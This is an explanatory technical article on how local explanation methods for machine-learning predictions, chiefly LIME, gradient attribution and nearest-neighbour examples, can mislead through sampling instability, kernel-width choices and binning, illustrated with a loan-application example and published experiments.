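# How local explanations of model predictions mislead: nearest neighbours, LIME and gradient attribution

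## What a local explanation claims

A local explanation explains why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. The applicant, the loan officer and a regulator may each want to know what in the application led to the refusal, but the model may be a neural network or a large collection of decision trees that nobody can read line by line. The usual remedy is post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure explains individual predictions after the model has been trained. Part of the demand for explanations is legal, and Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as already establishing a right to an explanation.

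A model is a function f that takes an input x (a list of numbers) and returns one number, f(x). For example, an invented loan applicant is 24 years old and has an income of €30,000, debts of €12,000 and three years in the present job. The model returns f(x) = 0.42 as the estimated probability of repayment, and the bank lends only above 0.50. The number 0.42 alone doesn't explain the prediction, so an explanation method must also use the scores that f gives to altered applications, the slope of f, or other applicants.

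*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, as a way to explain any classifier without access to its internals. LIME generates altered applications, called perturbed samples, by changing or removing parts of x. It then queries f on each sample and fits a small linear model g to the outputs. This g is a surrogate model, a simpler model that approximates f near one input. The fit minimises the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² over the samples, where z is a perturbed sample and z′ is the same sample written as a row of on/off switches, one per feature. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D from x grows, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly. A further penalty keeps g short enough to read. The coefficients of g are the explanation. They form a feature attribution, which gives each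 part of the input a score meant to show how much it mattered.

A gradient gives the slope of f at x, with one partial derivative per feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied it to image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They reasoned that if a class score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would measure that pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, so they approximated it near one image with its first-order Taylor expansion, a linear function whose weights are the derivatives at that image. If a pixel's derivative is large, a small change to that pixel changes the score a lot. A saliency map shows the sizes of the derivatives as brightness. For the loan, a derivative of −0.00002 with respect to debt means that one more euro of debt lowers the estimate by 0.00002. The approximation is exact only in the limit as the change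 shrinks to zero, and how far from x it stays accurate depends on how sharply f curves.

Nearest-neighbour explanation shows the training examples closest to x, in this case past applicants with similar figures. For neural networks, people often measure closeness between embeddings, the vectors of internal activations that represent the network's inputs. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that such examples can accompany the predictions of any type of model, provided the distance measure is meaningful. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) describes similar instances as evidence supporting a prediction. Used that way, a past applicant illustrates the prediction but does not approximate the model, because one applicant's record assigns no score to anyone else.

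An example becomes a surrogate only when someone adds the rule that f will give x the same label as its neighbour. Some researchers do intend examples to be used this way. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, pair a neural network with a nearest-neighbour system trained on the same data and treat the nearest-neighbour system as an interpretable proxy for the network. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) goes further and presents the proxy as a stand-in for the entire network, with the advantage over LIME that it is not limited to linear functions.

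A claim of that kind can be tested and can fail. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) took 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, found each image's nearest training image, and counted how often the neighbour's label matched the network's prediction. With last-layer embeddings, the match rate was 0.998 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.881 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). With first-layer embeddings, it fell to 0.328 on CIFAR-10 but was still 0.962 on MNIST. This suggests caution about the high match rates, because two classifiers that are nearly always right will nearly always agree, whatever each relies on.

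### Explanations as function approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that LIME, a regression, and the gradient, a derivative, solve the same type of problem. Given a class G of simple models, a neighbourhood of x (the set of inputs to treat as close to it) and a loss that measures how far a simple model g is from f, the explanation is the g in G with the smallest average loss over the neighbourhood. They require the loss to reach zero only when f and g agree throughout the neighbourhood. Eight methods fit this scheme, all with linear g.

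| Method | Neighbourhood of x | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Features switched on or off, with an exponential kernel as weights | Values of f |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched on or off, with weights from game theory | Values of f |
| Occlusion | One feature switched off at a time | The drop in f |
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | Values of f |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Slopes of f |
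| Plain gradient | x plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | Slopes of f |
| Integrated gradients | x multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes of f |
| Gradient × input | x multiplied by a factor that approaches 1 | Slopes of f |

Han and colleagues leave out nearest-neighbour explanation because they consider only feature attributions. They also exclude several popular image methods, including Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT. Some of these produce maps that barely depend on the model, and others can produce different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

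LIME's place in the table needs a qualification. Its surrogate takes on/off switches as input, while f may take amounts in euros, and Han and colleagues do not count this as true function approximation when the data are continuous. Even when f is linear, methods that add noise return the model's weights, whereas methods that switch or scale features return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Suppose the weight on debt is −0.00002 per euro and the applicant owes €12,000. The gradient is −0.00002, while LIME, with "off" meaning zero, gives −0.24. Both are right, but the first is the effect of one euro of debt and the second is the effect of the whole debt compared with having none. A bar chart without units does not show which of the two it plots.

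The best-known result in the paper is a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any model in the class G can achieve over the entire input space. If an explanation g from G fits f to within some error ε throughout one neighbourhood of x, there is always another neighbourhood of x in which the largest error of g is at least d(f, G). One such neighbourhood is the set of points on the straight line from x to the input where g is most wrong. The error at that input is the worst-case error of g, which by definition is at least d(f, G).

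The theorem is narrower than its name suggests. It concerns one fitted explanation applied to a second neighbourhood, and the same method may do well if refitted there. It proves that there is a neighbourhood where the explanation does badly, but that neighbourhood may stretch far from x and include an applicant unlike any the bank has seen. When f belongs to G, the distance d(f, G) is zero and the theorem proves nothing. The theorem therefore doesn't show that LIME or a gradient is wrong about the inputs a user cares about, only that an explanation can't be called the best without specifying the neighbourhood.

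The same holds for asking which method is best. In the paper's experiment with tabular data, the answer depended largely on the choice of perturbation. Han and colleagues trained models on two datasets, one of them a set of 9,871 applications for home-equity credit. They altered the features that each method had ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with less change counting as better. When they set these features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

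### Faithful, plausible, stable

Suppose the bank tells the applicant that debt counted most against the application. This explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes or does, for instance if lowering the debt figure raises the score more than comparable changes to the other figures. Its plausibility is how convincing a person finds it. An explanation can easily have one without the other. A loan officer will accept "debt" even if the model relied mostly on age, and would probably doubt a faithful explanation that named age, which is the one an auditor most needs to see.

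Stability is how little an explanation changes when the method is run again or when its settings or the input change slightly. If a second run on the same application ranks income first instead of debt, something is wrong with the procedure. If the explanation changes between an income of €29,900 and one of €30,100, the model may be the cause. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) stress in *Why do explanations fail?* that where a model's behaviour changes abruptly, a faithful explanation has to change with it. They distinguish unstable explanations from incompatible ones, where two methods disagree about the same prediction. They hold that LIME and SHAP can disagree while both are faithful, because the two methods start from different assumptions.

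An off-distribution input is one unlike those the model was trained on. A procedure that alters features one at a time can easily produce a 24-year-old applicant who has spent thirty years in their current job. The model will return a score for this person, since f accepts any list of numbers, but nothing in the training data constrained that score. If many perturbed samples are like this, the surrogate may describe f accurately in a region where no real applicant will fall.

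A reader can learn very little from even a faithful and stable explanation. An explanation rules out some of the functions, within a known class, that return 0.42 for this applicant. Günther and colleagues call it informative if the remaining functions form a less complex set, as measured by Rademacher complexity, which captures how well a set of functions can fit random noise. A gradient is uninformative in this sense when the class contains all differentiable functions. It excludes functions with a different slope at x, but the remaining functions can still take any shape a tiny distance away. If the reader also knows that f has low slopes and low curvature, the same gradient becomes informative.

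Günther and colleagues conclude that for complex black boxes, current methods give no tangible information unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation holds for nearby inputs. This strong conclusion fits the applicant, who has one prediction and one explanation, better than an engineer who can query f as often as needed.

### Four kinds of failure

The remedy for a misleading explanation depends on the source of the error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) separates four kinds of failure. Its title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. The paper treats every explanation as a surrogate used to answer questions about a model. Defining the task means choosing which questions count, which surrogates are admissible, and how to measure the error in an answer. The ideal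 explanation is the admissible surrogate with the smallest average error over the questions.

Estimation error is the gap between that ideal and what a finite computation returns. It includes variation across random seeds, datasets and settings, and missing statistical corrections. For example, two LIME runs on the same loan application draw different perturbed samples, so one can rank debt first and the other income. Drawing more samples shrinks the part of the gap caused by random sampling.

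Drawing more samples does not fix misspecification, where even the best explanation of the allowed form fits badly. For example, a different credit model might produce a score that peaks at about €12,000 of debt and falls off on both sides. The best straight line across the peak is almost flat, so it gives debt a weight near zero even though the score depends heavily on debt. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged when they introduced LIME that if f is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They also described a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro", which no list of present and absent image patches can express. They suggested estimating the quality of the fit on the perturbed samples and showing it to the user, so a poor fit of this kind can at least be detected.

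Non-identifiability leaves no such trace, because several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Suppose an application form records both annual income and monthly pay, and monthly pay is always a twelfth of annual income. A surrogate with all its weight on annual income and another with all its weight on monthly pay then give identical predictions for every consistent application, so no amount of consistent data can distinguish them. Changing one column alone would distinguish them, but it would create off-distribution inputs, such as an applicant who earns €30,000 a year and €5,000 a month. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems and recommends reporting the whole set of equally good explanations instead of an arbitrary one.

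The remaining kind is a mismatch between quantity and claim. The computation may be flawless, but someone uses the number to support a statement about something else. Suppose the loan officer reads the negative weight on debt and advises the applicant to pay off the debt to get the loan. The weight describes how the score responds to small changes in the debt column from its present value, with the other columns held fixed. Clearing €12,000 of debt is a much larger change, and it may alter other columns as well. Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn about such readings in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, because most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and these become causal effects only under rarely stated assumptions about how the data arose. Bove and colleagues regard gradient methods as faithful by design, because a formula defines them.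 That is fair for the slope, but the officer's advice is about the effect of paying off the debt.

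## Why LIME gives different answers on repeated runs

Two LIME runs on the same loan application can rank debt and income differently because each run draws its own perturbed samples. How often this happens depends on the algorithm's details.

### The algorithm

The surrogate g of Ribeiro and colleagues minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

The penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more. The procedure has six steps.

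1. **Build features.** Text gets one on/off switch per word, and an image gets one per superpixel, a patch of adjacent pixels. The usual way to cut the patches is an algorithm called quickshift, which, as Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) explain in *What does LIME really see in images?*, treats each pixel as a point with three colour and two position coordinates. For tables, the documentation of the LIME software library describes a default that sorts each numeric column into quartiles. The switch for income is then on when a sample's income falls in the applicant's own quartile.
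2. **Draw perturbed samples.** In the original version for words and superpixels, LIME picks at random how many features to keep and then which ones. For numeric columns, the library draws new values from a normal distribution with the column's mean and spread in the training data.
3. **Query f** on every sample.
4. **Weight the samples** by π.
5. **Fit a sparse linear model.** Ribeiro and colleagues first select K features with the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit those K by least squares. The library now defaults to ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the coefficients.
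6. **Report the coefficients.**

The second step involves randomness. With images, the first step can too, because the library picks a random seed for the segmentation unless the user sets one. Two runs may therefore divide the same image into different patches.

### How sampling gets into the coefficients

The model itself usually adds no randomness, since it returns the same f(z) whenever it receives the same z. Leaving penalties aside, the fitted coefficients are ŵ = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀWy, where Z has one row of switches per sample, W holds the weights and y holds the model's outputs. Let w* be the coefficients that LIME would reach with unlimited samples, and let r be the part of each output that this best linear fit misses. Then y = Zw* + r, and

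ŵ = w* + (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ZᵀWr.

If f is exactly linear in the switches, r is zero and every run with enough varied samples returns w*. Otherwise, each run averages r over a different set of samples, so a poor linear fit also makes the coefficients vary more between runs.

A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose the credit score is 0.42 with all switches on, 0.40 with either income or job tenure off, and 0.20 with both off. Switching income off costs 0.02 when tenure is on and 0.20 when tenure is off. A linear surrogate has room for only one income coefficient, so it averages the two. If tenure is off in half of the samples, the coefficient is 0.11. In a run of 100 samples it may easily be off in 55, which gives 0.119, or in 45, which gives 0.101. (This assumes equal weights, and income on in half of each group.)

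The lasso adds further instability. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, generated data from the formula x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, with three independent variables and no noise. Least squares would recover the three coefficients exactly. But the lasso path adds features one at a time, according to their correlation with the part of the output not yet explained, and those correlations vary from sample to sample. With 1,000 samples, x₃ entered before x₂ in roughly 20% of runs. An explanation limited to two features would have included the wrong second feature in those runs.

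Two features swap ranks more often when their coefficients are close in size or the sampling error is large. Suppose the true coefficients of debt and income are 0.10 and 0.08 in size, and each run estimates them independently with a standard error of 0.02. The estimated gap then has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of √(0.02² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.028. If the errors are normally distributed, the gap falls below zero, putting income first, in about 24% of runs. Using four times as many samples halves the standard errors and reduces this to about 8%.

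Two runs disagree more often than a single run swaps the features, because either run may be the one that swapped them. The two disagree in 2 × 0.24 × 0.76 ≈ 36% of pairs, and in about 14% after the fourfold increase. Halving the gap between the features requires four times the samples for the same swap rate.

### Measured instability

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest of 500 decision trees to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. The data covered 569 cases, and the forest reached about 95% accuracy on held-out cases. They ran LIME 100 times on one test case, with 1,000 samples per run and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied between runs.

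They then measured agreement over 20 runs with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The index was 0.61 for the top feature alone and 1.0 for the top two, so the runs always agreed on the leading pair but not on which of the two came first. With one feature per list, the index is the share of pairs of runs that agree. A value of 0.61 results when 15 runs name one feature and 5 runs (25%) name the other, which is close to the 24% swap rate in the loan example.

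The explanation of this often-cited case was less stable than most. Across 50 randomly chosen test cases from the same data, the index averaged 0.90 for the top feature and 0.80 for the top five. Results were much worse on a harder problem, for which Zhou and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to predict sepsis from 25 hospital measurements over 24 hours. LIME treats these as 600 separate features, and the index averaged only 0.54 for the top feature and 0.34 for the top five. So 1,000 samples may be nearly enough for one model and far too few for another.

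Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, distinguished three sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations: sampling variance, sensitivity to settings such as the number of samples and how far they spread, and differences in how credible explanations look from one input to another. To study the first two, they built synthetic data with eight features, split by a decision tree into six regions. Three features determined the label in each region. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point per region.

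Different runs picked different features. In three of the regions, LIME mostly reported the features that define the split between regions instead of the ones that matter inside the region. Drawing samples from a tenth of the original spread largely corrected this in the one region where this was tried, so the failure there came from too wide a neighbourhood and not from chance. One weakness of the experiment is that the "true" local features come from the rule that generated the labels, while LIME was explaining a forest that may have learned something else.

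Zhang and colleagues' text experiment shows why variation across inputs should be treated separately. They trained a classifier to tell posts about electronics from posts about cryptography. For one post, all 100 runs selected the same relevant words, including "crypto". For another, the selected words were uninformative. Zhang and colleagues count this as uncertainty about the model's credibility. But the classifier may rely on uninformative words, and if it does, the explanation is faithful and taking more samples should not change it. They also report a stable case, a random forest trained to imitate the COMPAS score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. On the two high-risk records they tested, LIME selected the same features, including race and age, with little variation between runs.

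### Small weights and the library's defaults

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, argue that LIME's sample weights make it unstable on images, although Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weights to make it fairly robust to sampling noise. Tan and colleagues use the Euclidean (L2) distance D between rows of switches, so D² equals the number of superpixels that are off. With a kernel width of 0.25, each superpixel that goes off multiplies the sample's weight by e⁻¹⁶. A typical sample of a 20-superpixel image has ten superpixels off and a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰.

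Errors with such small weights have almost no effect on the fit compared with the ridge penalty, which has a strength of 1. The penalty pushes all coefficients towards zero, and their order depends on the few samples that happen to lie closest to the image. Among 1,000 random samples of an image with 20 superpixels, the closest usually has three or four superpixels switched off. The top-ranked superpixels may be ranked there because they were switched off in that one sample.

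Tan and colleagues tested this on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, using the image classifier ResNet18 and ten random seeds per photograph. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the Jaccard index of the top 20 superpixels between runs was only about 0.4. For an image with 40 superpixels, two random choices of 20 would score about 0.33. The surrogate's R², the share of the variation in f's outputs that it reproduces, was close to zero. Giving all samples equal weight made LIME more stable, which supports their account. Removing the penalty helped only a little.

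The finding does not carry over directly to someone who runs the LIME library as it comes. The library's default width for images is indeed 0.25, but its default distance is cosine, and Tan and colleagues explicitly changed it to L2. They had a reason, since Ribeiro and colleagues had named L2 as the distance for images. But the same width means something entirely different on the two scales. The cosine distance between the full image and a sample with a share s of its superpixels on is 1 − √s, which never exceeds 1. For an image of 20 superpixels, the kernel formula gives these weights:

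| Superpixels off | Weight with L2 distance | Weight with cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.99 |
| 3 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.91 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.25 |

Some software changes the published formula. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_timeseries*, which builds on the LIME library, takes the square root of the kernel. That turns 10⁻⁷⁰ into about 10⁻³⁵ and 0.25 into 0.50, so the contrast remains. With cosine distance, the weights of 1,000 samples add up to hundreds, and a penalty of 1 hardly matters. Anyone who changes the distance without changing the width still risks the problem that Tan and colleagues describe. An explanation library from the DEEL research project uses Euclidean distance with a width of 45 by default, and its documentation warns that a width unsuited to the input size drives all similarities close to zero.

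Default settings do not make LIME stable either. Tan and colleagues also report results at a width of 5, where L2 weights are moderate and the weighting and the penalty make little difference. At that width, one variant of LIME samples almost identically to LIME itself, and its top-20 index was 0.66 with 1,024 samples. This suggests that ordinary sampling error alone can change a good part of a long list.

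Tan and colleagues propose that variant, GLIME-Binomial, as a repair. It draws samples close to the image and weights them equally, whereas LIME draws samples far from the image and then gives them almost no weight. With unlimited samples, the two methods give the same answer. Tan and colleagues prove that a number of samples proportional to d⁹·2⁸ᵈ·exp(8/σ²) is enough for LIME to come close to that answer, where d is the number of superpixels, and that d⁵·exp(4/σ²) is enough for GLIME-Binomial. They conclude that LIME needs exponentially more samples, but the theorems alone do not establish this, because they do not show that fewer samples would fail. The bounds are also very loose: at a width of 0.25, even the smaller one contains a factor of about 10²⁸, while the measured explanations settled down after 200 to 400 samples.

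There is another reason to be cautious about that fast convergence. Under the paper's formula, GLIME-Binomial at a width of 0.25 switches a superpixel off about once in nine million draws. A run of 1,024 samples on a 20-superpixel image makes only 20,480 draws, so nearly every run would consist of 1,024 copies of the unaltered image. If the code follows the formula, we can learn very little about the model from the reported index of 0.998.

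### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples, but the time this takes depends on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples, and around ten minutes for an image network. If the time grows in proportion to the number of samples, drawing four times as many would take under twelve seconds for the forest and around forty minutes for the network. Hardware is faster now, but many models are also much larger.

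S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, decides how many samples to draw. Each time the lasso is about to admit a feature, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be their correlations with the unexplained part of the output, and v the estimated variance of one sample's contribution to the difference. The feature enters only if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z·√(2v/n),

where n is the number of samples and Z is the normal quantile for the chosen confidence level (1.645 for 95%). The factor 2 is there because the test predicts whether a second, equally noisy run would give the same order. If the gap is too small, S-LIME increases n by the factor (Z/z)², where z is the gap divided by √(2v/n), and starts again.

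For the loan example, the same arithmetic gives z = 0.02/0.04 = 0.5 and a sample size about 11 times as large. With that many samples, income would come first in roughly 1% of runs, down from 24%.

On the breast-cancer case, S-LIME raised the index to 1.0 for the top one, two, three and four features and to 0.85 for the top five, with a cap of 10,000 samples. On the 50 sepsis cases, it raised the index for the top feature from 0.54 to 1.0, with a cap of 100,000. Without a cap, the test would keep adding samples forever when two features have equal influence, because they have no true order. Reporting a tie would be more honest in that case. Zhou and colleagues also caution that a linear model with a few features may not suit a recurrent network at all, even when S-LIME makes it repeatable.

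*BayLIME* (Zhao and colleagues, 2021) is a Bayesian version of LIME that combines the samples with prior beliefs about the coefficients, taken from sources such as other explanation methods. Each coefficient is a weighted average of its prior value and the estimate from the samples, with the more precise of the two given more weight.

Whether this helps depends on the prior. In the loan example, if the prior is as precise as the data, each coefficient is the midpoint of the prior mean and the estimate from the data. A prior centred on zero for both features halves both the gap between the coefficients and the noise, so the features still swap places in 24% of runs. Prior means of 0.10 for debt and 0.06 for income cut the swaps to about 2% of runs. If these two values are the wrong way round, income comes first in 76% of runs. A prior can therefore make explanations more repeatable by making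 them less dependent on the model.

*Statistical Stability Indices for LIME* (Visani et al., 2022) proposes two indices for diagnosing instability, both computed from repeated runs. The first measures whether the runs select the same features, and the second measures whether the confidence intervals of the coefficients overlap. Measuring these separately is useful because the selected features can stay the same while their coefficients vary widely. The indices do not measure faithfulness, so a surrogate that gave the same wrong explanation on every run would score perfectly.

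Optimal design is the statistical theory of choosing measurements so that the estimates are as precise as possible. *Green LIME* (2025) uses it to reduce the number of queries on tabular regression tasks. In the income and tenure example, a balanced design would query all four combinations equally often and return 0.11 every time. The LIME library offers a milder measure for tables, Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over each column's range. The classical theory of optimal design assumes a correct linear model with random measurement noise. In LIME, the noise is mostly the curvature of the model being explained, so another reasonable design could consistently return a different coefficient.

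DLIME removes random sampling, so every run gives the same answer. As Tan and colleagues summarise it, DLIME groups the training data by hierarchical clustering, finds the input's cluster through its nearest neighbours, and fits the linear model to that cluster. But the user needs access to the training data, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the clusters depend on how much data there is and that an unusual input may have few points nearby. An applicant in a sparse part of the data would get an explanation fitted to people who are not much like them. There is also still sampling error, which now comes from which past applicants happened to be in the training set, and rerunning DLIME can't reveal it.

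### Why a fixed seed is not a remedy

If the user fixes the LIME library's random seed, and the segmentation seed too for images, LIME draws the same samples each time and returns the same coefficients. But the standard error in the loan example is still 0.02. A randomly chosen seed has a 24% chance of putting income first, and if it does, every later run will repeat the mistake. Fixing the seed also removes the variation between runs, which was the only visible sign that the order was uncertain. A bank could also try several seeds and keep the one that gives the explanation it prefers.

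A fixed seed lets an auditor reproduce a reported explanation exactly. It also helps a developer compare two versions of a model, because both versions receive the same perturbed samples and part of the sampling error may cancel in the difference. For a single explanation, the developer can run LIME under several seeds chosen in advance and report the spread, which takes no more computation than one long run with the same total number of samples. If debt ranks first in 15 of 20 runs, the lender can tell the applicant that debt and income matter about equally, which the evidence supports better than either ranking.

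## How the size of the neighbourhood changes LIME's answer

With a fixed kernel width and unlimited samples, every LIME run on the loan application would return the same coefficients, w*. These coefficients are the best linear fit over a weighted set of inputs, and the kernel width determines how much each input counts. Changing the width changes the regression problem, so it can change w* even with unlimited samples.

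A model with a single input shows how large the effect can be. Take f(z) = z³ − 3z, explain it at z = 0, and give nearby inputs Gaussian weights with standard deviation s. Because the weights are symmetric around zero, the slope of the best line is the weighted average of z·f(z) divided by the weighted average of z². Under a Gaussian, z² averages s² and z⁴ averages 3s⁴, so

slope = (3s⁴ − 3s²)/s² = 3s² − 3.

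| s | Slope of the best line | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.25 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +9 | 0.46 |

The true derivative at zero is −3, and the slope approaches it only as s shrinks. Each slope is still correct for its own neighbourhood. The function falls near zero and rises further out, where the cubic term dominates. At s = 1 the two effects cancel, so the explanation gives no weight to the model's only input. A user who checked R² would see 0 and have reason to distrust the explanation. At s = 2 the line's slope has the opposite sign to the derivative, but the line reproduces nearly half of the variation, so the fit looks less alarming.

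### The same answer from averaged gradients

Averaging the derivative of f, 3z² − 3, over the Gaussian gives the same formula, 3s² − 3. Integration by parts shows that, for any smooth model that doesn't grow too fast, the slope of the best linear fit under Gaussian weights centred on x equals the average gradient under those weights. SmoothGrad computes that average directly from the gradients at noisy copies of x.

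Agarwal and colleagues (2021) established this link for C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to x and uses no bins or switches. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, summarise the result as showing that LIME without bins gives explanations close to those of gradient methods. C-LIME's width and SmoothGrad's noise level are therefore the same setting. If the two methods agree at matching values, a developer has in effect run one calculation twice, so the agreement is not evidence that the neighbourhood was sensible.

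Image LIME samples inputs much further from x. According to *What does LIME really see in images?*, LIME's coefficients for smooth models resemble integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. Integrated gradients averages the model's slopes along the path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the real one.

### How bins can hide a feature

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that the width can matter even for a linear model, which has the same slope everywhere, once LIME sorts values into bins. They assume that f is linear, that the samples come from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ for every feature, and that the surrogate has no penalty. Each sample z has weight exp(−‖z − x‖²/(2ν²)), where ‖z − x‖ is its Euclidean distance from the input x.

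Multiplying the sampling distribution of feature j by the kernel gives another normal distribution, with mean μ̃ = (ν²μ + σ²x)/(ν² + σ²) and variance σ̃² = ν²σ²/(ν² + σ²). Here μ is the feature's mean in the training data and x its value in the explained input. With many samples, the coefficient of the feature approaches

β = −a·θ/(α(1 − α)),

where a is the model's own weight on the feature and α is the probability that the new distribution gives to the input's bin. θ is σ̃² times the difference between the density at the bin's upper edge and the density at its lower edge. The formula is easier to read when rearranged: β equals a times the difference between the feature's mean inside the bin and its mean outside it.

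If those two means are equal, the coefficient is zero however large a is. This happens when μ̃ lies exactly in the middle of the bin. With m as the midpoint, the critical width satisfies

ν² = σ²(x − m)/(m − μ),

which has a solution only if m lies between the training mean and the input's value.

Suppose incomes in the training data average €25,000 with a standard deviation of €10,000, and the credit model adds 0.00001 to the score per euro of income. The applicant's €30,000 then falls in the third quartile, which runs from €25,000 to about €31,700.

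| Kernel width ν | Mean income in the bin minus mean outside | Coefficient of "income in third quartile" |
|---|---|---|
| €3,000 | −€2,700 | −0.027 |
| €6,900 | 0 | 0 |
| €10,000 | +€1,300 | +0.013 |
| Very wide | +€4,300 | +0.043 |

The negative sign in the first row comes from which samples are compared, not from rounding. With a narrow kernel around €30,000, most of the samples outside the bin lie just above its upper edge, so the outside group earns more than the inside group. The coefficient describes that comparison correctly, but the applicant will read the bar chart as showing that her income counted against her.

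Garreau and von Luxburg showed that a coefficient can vanish, using ten features and the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂. At ν = 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two slopes are equal in size. At ν = 0.53, the second coefficient vanished but the first did not. The eight irrelevant features correctly received coefficients near zero. The paper's abstract describes the coefficients as proportional to the gradient, but the constant of proportionality differs between features, so the coefficients can rank features differently from the gradient.

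By default, the LIME library measures distance between rows of switches, not between incomes. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* covers this default. For a linear model, the width then drops out of the coefficient, because switching income off reduces a sample's weight by the same factor whichever bin the sample falls in. The last row of the table therefore applies at every width. For non-linear models the width still matters, and Garreau and von Luxburg show that a coefficient can again become zero at certain widths.

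In the income and tenure example, the income coefficient of 0.11 came from weighting all samples equally, as a very wide kernel does. At σ = 1, samples with tenure off carry 27% of the total weight, and the coefficient is 0.07. As the kernel narrows, the coefficient approaches 0.02, which is how much the prediction falls when income alone is switched off.

Under the default, the explanation also depends only on which bins the input falls in. Applicants earning €26,000 and €31,000 get the same explanation if their other bins match, whatever the model does between those incomes. An applicant earning €32,000 may get a completely different one. For decision trees and other models that divide the inputs into regions, the theory explains artefacts that Garreau and von Luxburg consider potentially misleading.

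### Why a very narrow kernel fails

Making the kernel as narrow as possible, as the cubic example suggests, can fail in practice. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), whose method *s-LIME* is unrelated to Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME, trained a random forest on a public dataset of wines, turned off the binning, and explained one wine at three kernel widths. At 0.1, every coefficient was zero. The ranking of the features differed between 0.75, which they give as the default for tabular data, and 100. They also plotted R² against the width for two wines, and the surrogate never accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the forest's output.

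At a width of 0.1, nearly all the weight fell on the wine itself, and a single point does not determine a slope. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) traces such zeros to the ridge penalty, the same effect that Tan and colleagues described for images. It argues for removing the penalty, since ridge regression is meant for noisy data and the model's outputs contain no noise. Removing it may not be enough when the features are binned. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that at small widths only samples with every switch on keep a noticeable weight, and a regression on identical rows can return only a constant.

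The wine experiment used a random forest, whose output changes in steps. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so even a perfect local method would return zeros at a small enough width. Gaudel and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their own method. The concentration of the weights supports their explanation of LIME's failure, but a smooth model would have been a clearer test.

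Like GLIME-Binomial, s-LIME draws equally weighted samples at the intended distance from x. For images, it fades superpixels partly towards black instead of switching them off. Its coefficients approach the gradient as the width shrinks. It can't explain text models, because words can't be partly removed.

With each method at its best width, s-LIME's average R² for a neural network on the COMPAS data was 0.79, against 0.31 for LIME. For the image network AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.84 and 0.55. For a random forest on COMPAS, both methods scored 0.30. Part of s-LIME's advantage may come from the measure, since a surrogate is easier to fit to a smaller neighbourhood. Another comparison avoids this problem by using a logistic regression on COMPAS, because its important features can be read directly from the model. Explanations from s-LIME recovered all of these features, while those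 from LIME recovered 52% on average.

No single width was best for complex models. For a deep network that classified the light curves of stars, s-LIME's R² peaked at a width of 0.0001 on one curve, 0.003 on another and 0.02 on a third. For a simple logistic regression on the same data, the best widths did not change from curve to curve.

### Choosing a width

Visani and colleagues treat the choice of kernel width as a trade-off between fit and stability. On a toy curve with one input, widening the kernel made the coefficients more repeatable but lowered R², the measure of fit. In their method, OptiLIME, the user sets a target R² and the algorithm searches for the widest kernel that reaches it.

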